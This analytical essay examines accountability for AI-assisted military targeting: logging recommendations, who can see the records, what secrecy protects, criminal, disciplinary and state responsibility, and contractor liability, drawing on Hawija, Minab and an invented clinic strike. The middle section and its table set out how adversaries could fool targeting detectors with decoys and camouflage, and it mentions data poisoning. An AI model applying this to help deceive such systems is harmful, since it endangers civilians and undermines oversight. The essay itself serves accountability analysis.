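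By a rough estimate, video needs far more storage than records of the software's recommendations. If a record with its image takes up five megabytes, 5,000 recommendations a day produce 25 gigabytes, or about nine terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. A hundred drones that each send five megabits of video a second all day produce 5.4 terabytes a day, or almost 2,000 a year. A headquarters could keep just ten minutes of video for each of 500 approved strikes, which is under 200 gigabytes a day. It would then have no video of the targets that people rejected or of anything the software missed.

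Bandwidth matters most for units near the front. Over a link of one megabit a second, each five-megabyte record takes 40 seconds to send, and a hundred take more than an hour. A unit can store the records locally and send them later, but it may lose them if the enemy destroys or captures its computers.

A tamper-evident log gives some protection against later changes. The software calculates a short code from each record and includes that code in the next one. If someone alters record 4471, its code no longer matches the one in record 4472. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the unit should regularly send the latest code to someone outside its chain of command, such as an inspector general. The code is short enough to send over a poor connection.

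A tamper-evident log does not ensure that its entries are true. On the morning after the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because he had not seen "hard evidence". Such a log would have preserved his answer unchanged. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) explains that this answer kept other accountability procedures from starting.

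The greatest drawback of a complete archive is probably the security risk. An enemy who obtained it would learn what American sensors can see, which radios they can intercept and which objects they miss. Armed forces can encrypt the archive, split it between sites and log everyone who opens it, but they can't delete it quickly, because investigators may need it years later. Journalists took four years to reveal the Dutch role in Hawija, and the video turned up only after almost ten. If armed forces had erased their records after a year, investigators of either Hawija or al-Qaim would have had none to examine.

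### Who can see the records?

A commander has the easiest access, at least in principle, and can order staff to open the headquarters' own logs. Records held by an intelligence agency or a supplier are harder to get. Central Command's answers about al-Qaim suggest that even a command may be unable to connect a strike with the software used in it. It is not publicly known whether Maven's logs would make that connection possible today.

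Internal investigators can usually see more secret material than anyone else who looks into a strike, and they can be thorough. After a 2023 strike in Syria killed a civilian instead of an al-Qaeda leader, investigators travelled to Iraq and Jordan, and trained beforehand to recognise their own biases, according to 3 News Now. But the question they are given often limits what they find. If they are asked only whether civilians died, they will not establish whether a detector mislabelled a car. Adding "Did AI contribute to this target, and which version?" to the assessment form would take almost no effort once the records contain the answer.

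Independent testers need thousands of records, including those of rejected recommendations, because an error rate can't be calculated from a single strike. CSET advises units to share performance data with data scientists and testers, and the AutoPractices toolkit warns governments against relying on a supplier's claims or an ally's test results. Marijan expects armed forces to do most such audits internally because classification keeps outsiders away, and the 2023 Political Declaration asks for no more than internal audits.

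Legislators can demand records but often depend on the ministry to tell them which ones exist. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of its agreements with eight companies whose AI it would run on classified networks. She had first asked in March. In the July letter she asked, among other things, which AI tools the department uses to select targets and how it validates their accuracy. NBC News reported that other lawmakers had asked whether Maven identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person verified it. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered either letter publicly, and it has not published its inquiry into Minab.

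When legislators do get an answer, it may be wrong. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Sorgdrager inquiry found the minister had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information. In 2018, the British defence secretary told parliament about a strike in Syria that had killed one civilian, but Dyke and Graham-Harrison (2023) found that the coalition's casualty records did not include it. A legislator can catch such errors only by comparing the statement with a record the minister did not write.

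Allies can be as unable as outsiders to check the intelligence behind a strike, even when their own pilots drop the bombs. At Hawija, the Dutch had no intelligence of their own and could not verify what the Americans gave them. Countries outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, attacked targets without full access to the intelligence before or after a strike. They could still refuse, and Airwars learned that at least one other ally had declined the Hawija mission based on the available intelligence. The Netherlands now wants written understandings with its partners before it joins a coalition. Just Security also reports a recommendation that the Dutch ministry consider the time between the last intelligence update and the use of a weapon. An ally could ask for the date of that update with every machine-generated target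 without seeing the image or the model.

Courts can order governments to produce evidence, and judges can examine secret records in private, but many cases end before that stage. In 2010, an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over the 1998 missile attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it considered the decision to attack a political question. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. A domestic criminal investigation may get further. German prosecutors and judges examined in detail how Colonel Klein used his informant. No court appears to have examined the log of an AI recommendation behind a strike.

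Victims get the least information. The military sent Al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence that did not explain how he had died, and his brother says the military paid them nothing. It could tell them whether the car was the intended target, and why, without disclosing the detector's settings. Victims can also hold evidence that the military lacks. According to NL Times, the Iraqi organisation Ashor says it repeatedly offered the Dutch government a database of more than 300 Hawija victims but never got a reply from the defence ministry.

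Members of the public rely on freedom-of-information laws, official summaries and leaks. A 2019 request by Airwars eventually led to the release of Dutch documents showing that the officer who could veto the Hawija strike had known the damage might exceed the official estimate. Central Command has also told Airwars which of the group's casualty reports it had reviewed, and published short reasons for rejecting some. These releases concern the results of strikes. MeriTalk notes that neither the Pentagon nor its AI suppliers have published the agreements between them.

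### What does secrecy protect?

Militaries have a serious case for withholding parts of the record. If an enemy learns that a system labels buildings with roof aerials and parked vehicles as command posts, it can hide both at its real headquarters and place them at an empty building or a clinic. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system works could help someone poison its data or interfere with it. Defence officials can also argue that separate facts reveal more when an enemy combines them.

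That argument is much stronger for some facts than for others.

| Fact | What an enemy could do with it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Very little, especially once its supplier advertises it | Weak |
| The review procedure | Little, though exact review times could show how often to move a launcher | Weak, except for exact times |
| Overall error rate | Little, because the figure does not reveal when the software fails | Weak |
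| Error rate by weather, terrain or camouflage | Move in snow, or copy the camouflage that works best | Strong while the model is in use |
| Casualty findings | Use them as propaganda; it often knows already where the bombs fell | Weak |
| Features and thresholds behind a label | Hide real targets and build convincing decoys | Strong |
| Image times and intercepted signals | Work out when satellites pass and which radios to stop using | Strong |

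If a force published even a system's overall error rate every month, an enemy that had just changed its camouflage could watch for a rise. A yearly figure combining several theatres would reveal much less and still show legislators whether the software was improving. Bloomberg's 2024 publication of Maven's accuracy in bad weather was riskier. No public report links those figures to a successful deception, but an armed force that had been deceived would be unlikely to disclose it.

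Casualty findings are the easiest to test because governments already publish them. The Pentagon has reported civilian deaths from its operations and corrected its figures for earlier years, as Task & Purpose describes. Publishing these findings doesn't help an enemy hide a launcher. The harm to the government is mainly political, which may explain some of the reluctance to publish.

Armed forces also disclose their use of AI when it suits them. Moore named Maven and said that it had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, which revealed to the Houthis, the armed group firing on ships there, what the software was being used to find. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper praised AI during the war with Iran without identifying any system. The Pentagon has announced that over 1.3 million employees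 have used its AI tools, but Warren criticises this figure because it measures use and not safeguards. None of these statements ties a recommendation to a particular strike or gives an error rate, so nobody can judge from them how well the software works.

The Dutch defence ministry has introduced a more orderly approach, a "transparency test" to decide what it can release before, during and after an operation. It has also admitted that for too long it used uncertainty about casualties as a reason to stay silent. A ministry could apply the same test to each field in the sample record. It might release the result and the review procedure within weeks, and the age of the evidence once the operation was over, but keep the detector's thresholds secret while the model was in use.

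For al-Qaim, Central Command could start by answering "yes" or "no" to whether Maven was involved in the strike on one car. An enemy would learn almost nothing from the answer, because the command's technology chief had already said that Maven helped to find that night's targets. To answer, the command would need the first line of the sample record, which connects a recommendation to a bomb.

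## Who is responsible when a recommendation is wrong?

The log proves that the officer approved the strike on the clinic at 02:07. But she did not write the matching program, choose what the screen displayed or decide how many targets her shift would review. A criminal court, a superior officer and a bereaved family would each ask a different question about her role in the mistake and the roles of everyone else involved.

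### Who knew what?

In this invented case, the keeper of the no-strike list knew that many entries gave the location of a site's front gate instead of the building itself. An engineer at the software company had noted in January that the program would miss any entry more than 50 metres from the building. The keeper did not know about this limit and the engineer did not know how common gate addresses were, so an email between them could have saved the clinic.

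| Person or body | What they knew | What they controlled | Responsibility that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Many entries gave the gate | The accuracy and format of the list | Discipline, if a rule required checks |
| Analyst | The image was eleven days old | What went into the target folder | Discipline for careless work; criminal liability for knowingly hiding evidence of a clinic |
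| Operator (the officer) | The screen gave no date | The approval, a phone call, the source list she never opened | Discipline; criminal liability if she knowingly took an unjustified risk, though courts differ on this |
| Legal adviser | The label and the damage estimate | The advice, but not the decision | Discipline or professional sanctions |
| Commander | Staff approved targets within minutes | Delegation, staffing and the number of targets | Discipline; criminal liability for unlawful orders or for ignoring subordinates' crimes |
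| Procurement official | The display hid second labels | The contract and the acceptance tests | Administrative penalties |
| Developer | The 50-metre limit | The program, its default settings and the warnings to the customer | Claims under the contract; lawsuits, with strong defences |
| State | All of this, but in separate offices | Rules, budgets and staff numbers | State responsibility and compensation |

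British forces would add a policy adviser. According to an article in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and the policy adviser whether it would be wise. Neither adviser could have corrected the label on this building without information the officer lacked.

### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

A war crime requires a guilty mind, so most mistaken strikes are not crimes. Lawyers disagree about which mental states qualify. Additional Protocol I makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a grave breach. In the *Galić* case, the judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not negligence (failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed).

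The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally sets a higher standard than recklessness, requiring that a person intend a result or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the *Lubanga* case in 2014, the court's appeal judges read those words as requiring virtual certainty. Some scholars still argue that recklessness should be enough for attacks on civilians. The dispute affects Britain, which belongs to the ICC, more directly than the United States or Iran, which don't.

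| What the officer was thinking | Under the *Galić* reading | Under the ICC's stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a working clinic, and nobody there is fighting." | War crime | War crime |
| "This could easily be a clinic, but the aircraft is leaving." | Probably a war crime | Probably not |
| She never considered it, but a careful officer would have | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| She made every feasible check and was still wrong | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

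On the facts given, she probably belongs in the third row. She could see that the date was missing, but a prosecutor would have to prove that she recognised a serious danger of hitting civilians. The same dispute would arise over the UN inquiry's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab if a court ever tried an individual for that strike.

A commander who sets a policy may be more certain that errors will occur than an officer who approves one strike. If he orders attacks on 100 buildings, each with a well-calibrated 87% chance of being a command post, about 13 will be something else. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is less than one in a million. He can be virtually certain that some strikes will hit the wrong building, but he doesn't know which ones, and he would spare those buildings if he did. A court probably wouldn't call this an intentional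 attack on civilians. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the policy was indiscriminate.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof defends the high bar for punishing individuals. She thinks nobody should face criminal punishment for a wartime act if nobody acted wilfully. She worries that a person accused of recklessness can always reply that accidents happen in war.

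If an officer's guilt depends on what she knew, a headquarters that hides the label "clinic" on its decision-support display makes her harder to convict. Showing the label would protect patients but expose her to more legal risk. A recklessness standard only partly corrects this, because it also requires that she was aware of the danger. Relying on criminal law to improve these displays is therefore unwise.

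### Can the commander answer for the software?

The criminal doctrine of command responsibility applies when subordinates commit crimes, the commander knew or should have known, and the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have the subordinates punished. It is much narrower than the principle soldiers often cite, that a commander is responsible for everything the unit does.

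Software can't be one of those subordinates because it has no intentions and therefore can't commit a crime or be court-martialed. If the detector's mistake led the officer to make an honest mistake, there is no crime for which her commander could be held responsible under this doctrine.

Command responsibility could apply if an officer spent a month knowingly approving attacks on buildings that were probably civilian, and her commander read the logs and did nothing. The commander can also be liable for his own orders. If he ordered his staff to approve targets without looking at evidence of civilians, prosecutors could charge him for the order itself, without relying on command responsibility. Some scholars have suggested extending the doctrine to machines by analogy. A duty to know a system's limits before using it would be simpler, and superiors could enforce it through discipline.

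### Military discipline

Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness that is not a war crime. Negligent dereliction of duty is an offense under American military law, and superiors can reprimand officers or remove them from command without a trial.

Crootof groups Minab with two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan. After the first, which hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Its investigators found that some had broken the law of armed conflict, but its leaders said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military punished nobody for the second strike, in Kabul in 2021.

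Senior officers therefore largely decide whether anyone is punished, and they may have helped create the conditions for the mistake. In the clinic case, the commander could reprimand the officer for never opening the source list, even though the number of targets he set left her little time to do so. He cannot discipline the engineer, who works for a private company.

### State responsibility and compensation

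A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no single member is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". For the clinic's patients, it could be enough to show that the forces as a whole failed to take a feasible step to verify the target. They would not have to show that one person knew about both the gate and the 50-metre limit.

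Crootof points out that a gap remains, because a state owes nothing under the law of state responsibility for a strike that broke no rule of international law, however many people died. Even when a state did break a rule, its victims may receive nothing, because they usually can't sue a foreign government over its military operations, and the American statute that pays for damage abroad excludes combat.

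Governments sometimes pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did after its warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims. The agreement was part of the settlement of a case that Iran had brought to the International Court of Justice, whereas relatives of a single bystander rarely have a government with that much leverage to press their claim.

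Crootof proposes permanent mechanisms to compensate civilians for wartime accidents. Victims would receive some recognition and money, and armed forces would have a financial reason to make fewer mistakes. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Such a scheme could therefore cover many cases in which AI might play a part, without requiring families to prove that it did.

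A government that pays the families of civilians it kills by mistake could come to treat those deaths as a routine expense, and payments from a central fund would put little pressure on the headquarters that made the mistake. But a payment need not replace an investigation or a punishment, and most families now receive only a letter or nothing.

### Suing the company that built the software

Families might try to sue the developer, since the engineer knew about the 50-metre limit. In the United States, they would probably lose.

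One obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch would not open. The maker of military equipment is protected from claims over its design if three things are true:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

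A contract that ordered "a search radius of 50 metres" would fit the defence well. The defence would apply less clearly if the Pentagon had asked for "accurate matching" and left the radius to the company. It is even harder to apply to a machine-learning model, because developers do not write the model's detailed behaviour and no official can approve that behaviour line by line. The third condition would matter most here. The company could lose the defence if it never passed on the engineer's note.

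A supplier whose software worked as ordered during a strike has a strong case for getting a US lawsuit dismissed. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes* sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Congress had kept the government's immunity for the combat activities of its forces, and the judges held that a lawsuit against the contractors would undermine that choice. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protects contractors who disobey military instructions.

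The government can still claim under the contract, refuse to renew it, or seek damages if the supplier knowingly lied about test results to get paid. Crootof thinks contractors make dependable products mainly because they hope for future contracts, while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. That incentive works only if the buyer finds out about the defects, so the supplier loses nothing from a wrong label in a strike that nobody investigates.

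### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The programmers of a weapon that learns can't predict what it will do, and they may have warned the buyer of this. The commander who sends it out doesn't control which target it picks. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do.

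His argument does not directly apply to the officer, because she chose the target, could have refused it, and knew that software makes mistakes. Wood and Rebera make the same distinction in their example of the unarmed person wrongly flagged as a threat. They add that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability could be dangerous, so not knowing how it works does not automatically excuse them.

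But Wood and Rebera also warn that a person in the loop may lack the understanding, time or mental capacity to intervene. If the officer's screen had shown a fresh image and two apparently independent sources, and the detector had still been wrong because of an unnoticed blue tint, she would have acted reasonably and been mistaken. An honest and careful human analyst could have misled her in the same way, so that kind of blameless error is not new. A reviewer who has 20 seconds for each name is closer to Sparrow's case. He formally makes the decision, but he has little more control over which names are wrong than a commander has over an autonomous weapon.

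The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish fears misplaced blame rather than a gap in responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human takes the blame for a system that person barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, she argued, protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on human error although the design of the controls and displays had contributed to it.

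The officer is an obvious candidate for blame because her name is next to the approval, while it takes an expert to explain the hidden label and the 50-metre limit. The military record only partly fits Elish's account. The United States punished a general as well as people close to the attack in Kunduz, but it punished nobody for Kabul or for the airliner. Crootof notes that it described all three as tragic incidents, mistakes or accidents. The operator may take the blame inside the organisation, or nobody may be blamed because the event is called an accident.

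A third view is that ordinary responsibility is enough if armed forces assign duties in advance. Wood's comparison with dog handlers fits this view because he leaves responsibility with the person who decides to use the system. Other people can also have duties. The list's keeper could be required to give a building's outline, the engineer to report known limits to every user, and the procurement official to reject a display that hides the second label. After the strike, an investigator could then check whether each person had carried out their duties.

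This view is the most convincing of the three for decision support, because most of the failures in the clinic case were ordinary ones that someone could have prevented. One limit is that somebody has to think of the duty before the accident, which is difficult with a new system. Another is that even a well-calibrated system will sometimes be wrong when everyone does their duty, so some deaths will warrant compensation without good grounds to blame anyone.

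### When a commander ignores a correct warning

In the reverse case, the software correctly reports "clinic, 85%", but an informant insists that the building is a command post, and the commander orders the strike.

The warning weakens his legal position, because the log shows that he knew of a specific danger. Under the *Galić* reading, he might be guilty of a war crime if he had no good reason to prefer the informant. If he had one, such as that a patrol had just come under fire from the building, the warning alone would not prove him reckless.

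His defence also depends on how often the warnings are right. In the earlier invented example, software that checked 1,000 targets raised about 58 warnings, 8 of them correct. A commander who dismissed every warning would be correct about 50 times but would attack eight wrong targets. He could truthfully say that most warnings were false, but that would justify a quick check of each one rather than ignoring them all.

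Crootof blames automation bias for much of the *Vincennes* disaster, because the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter. The Navy's 1988 investigation put the emphasis elsewhere, concluding that the equipment had worked as designed and had shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was diving towards the ship. If both accounts are sound, the crew accepted a false label and overlooked a correct altitude on the same system.

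An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can share the blame with the developer and the headquarters, but one who wrongly overrides a recommendation bears the blame alone. Punishing officers for overriding software would therefore teach those who care about their careers to accept its recommendations. To avoid this, investigators should judge both acceptance and refusal by whether the officer had good reasons at the time, and forces should ask for a recorded reason in both cases.

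### What the suppliers say

Palantir has maintained, both after Minab and in its replies to European critics, that customers control the software and answer for the data. This is reasonable when the problem is an old entry in a government database. It is less convincing when the problem is the platform's design, since Palantir helps determine which checks Maven can run and what users can see. Palantir reportedly added checking tools after Minab, which shows that a supplier can do something about the problem.

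Anthropic, whose model Claude has run inside Maven, agrees with Palantir about individual attacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The only uses he refused to allow were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which he considered current models too unreliable. He added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that these limits concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions. Neither limit would have stopped Claude from summarising the evidence about the clinic for an officer who then approved the strike.

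Anthropic would probably never have learned of that summary, either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the limits are purely contractual. Anthropic can't enforce them technically and can't directly see how the department uses the model. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but the company can't read the scores. It is hard to hold a supplier responsible for a use it can't see, though it remains responsible for what it told the buyer about the model's weaknesses.

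The Pentagon objects to suppliers setting any such limits. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Such a ban would cover much of what Maven does. Michael's description doesn't match the court's account, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and only two remained in dispute. Amodei also wrote that the department was already using Claude for operational planning.

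A better argument for the Pentagon is that a military responsible for an operation needs tools that will not refuse to work in the middle of it. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that concern on 25 September, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). By two votes to one, the judges upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the law behind the designation did not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

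A month earlier, the California court had struck down the other designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Washington judges saw no such retaliation and, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, attributed the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its contracts.

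On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

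In the Washington case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges still found that the company could influence the model, because it had trained it and could in theory supply updates. If training gives a developer that much influence over military operations, the developer can't easily claim to have had no part in a bad recommendation. The case was about procurement, though, and did not decide who is liable for a mistaken strike.

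Crootof takes Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons seriously because contractors usually have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. She also thinks private companies are too weak a check to rely on. The dispute supports both points, since suppliers know things about their models that the military needs to know, and one supplier that attached conditions to its warning lost its contracts. Requiring suppliers to disclose known failures, without letting them veto lawful uses, would address part of each side's concern.

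### One named person for each attack

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate a specific individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. This would stop everyone in the chain from blaming someone else. A person who knows that an inquiry would start with her also has a reason to check the evidence for the target, such as how old the image is.

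The approving officer's ability to review a recommendation depends first on time. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, but that figure applies only if one person approves them all in turn. Fourteen officers, each working one 12-hour shift, could spend ten minutes on each target. A force that can deliver 1,000 strikes a day can probably find 14 qualified officers, so if they had too little time, that would largely be the force's own choice.

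She also needs the information that her original screen left out, or she would be held responsible for a number with no explanation. War on the Rocks suggests using AI to challenge each recommendation with legal, ethical and strategic objections. That could give her a specific reason to reject one, though a second program built on the same data might repeat the first one's mistake.

Authority is the hardest of the three to provide. The officer in the clinic case could refuse a strike, but she couldn't widen the 50-metre search, correct the no-strike list or reduce the number of targets. If her commander expects 40 approvals a night and asks her to explain each refusal but never an approval, she has little power to refuse in practice. Officially naming her as the responsible person would then create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

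The proposal would work better if it named more than one responsible person. The officer would answer for the decision on this building, including whether she asked the obvious questions. Other named people would answer for the no-strike list, the software's settings and the approved version of the model. The commander would answer for the number of targets and the time allowed to review them. If a date is missing and the strike can safely wait, the officer would need the right to stop it until someone supplies the date, and her superiors should have to record their reasons if they overrule her.
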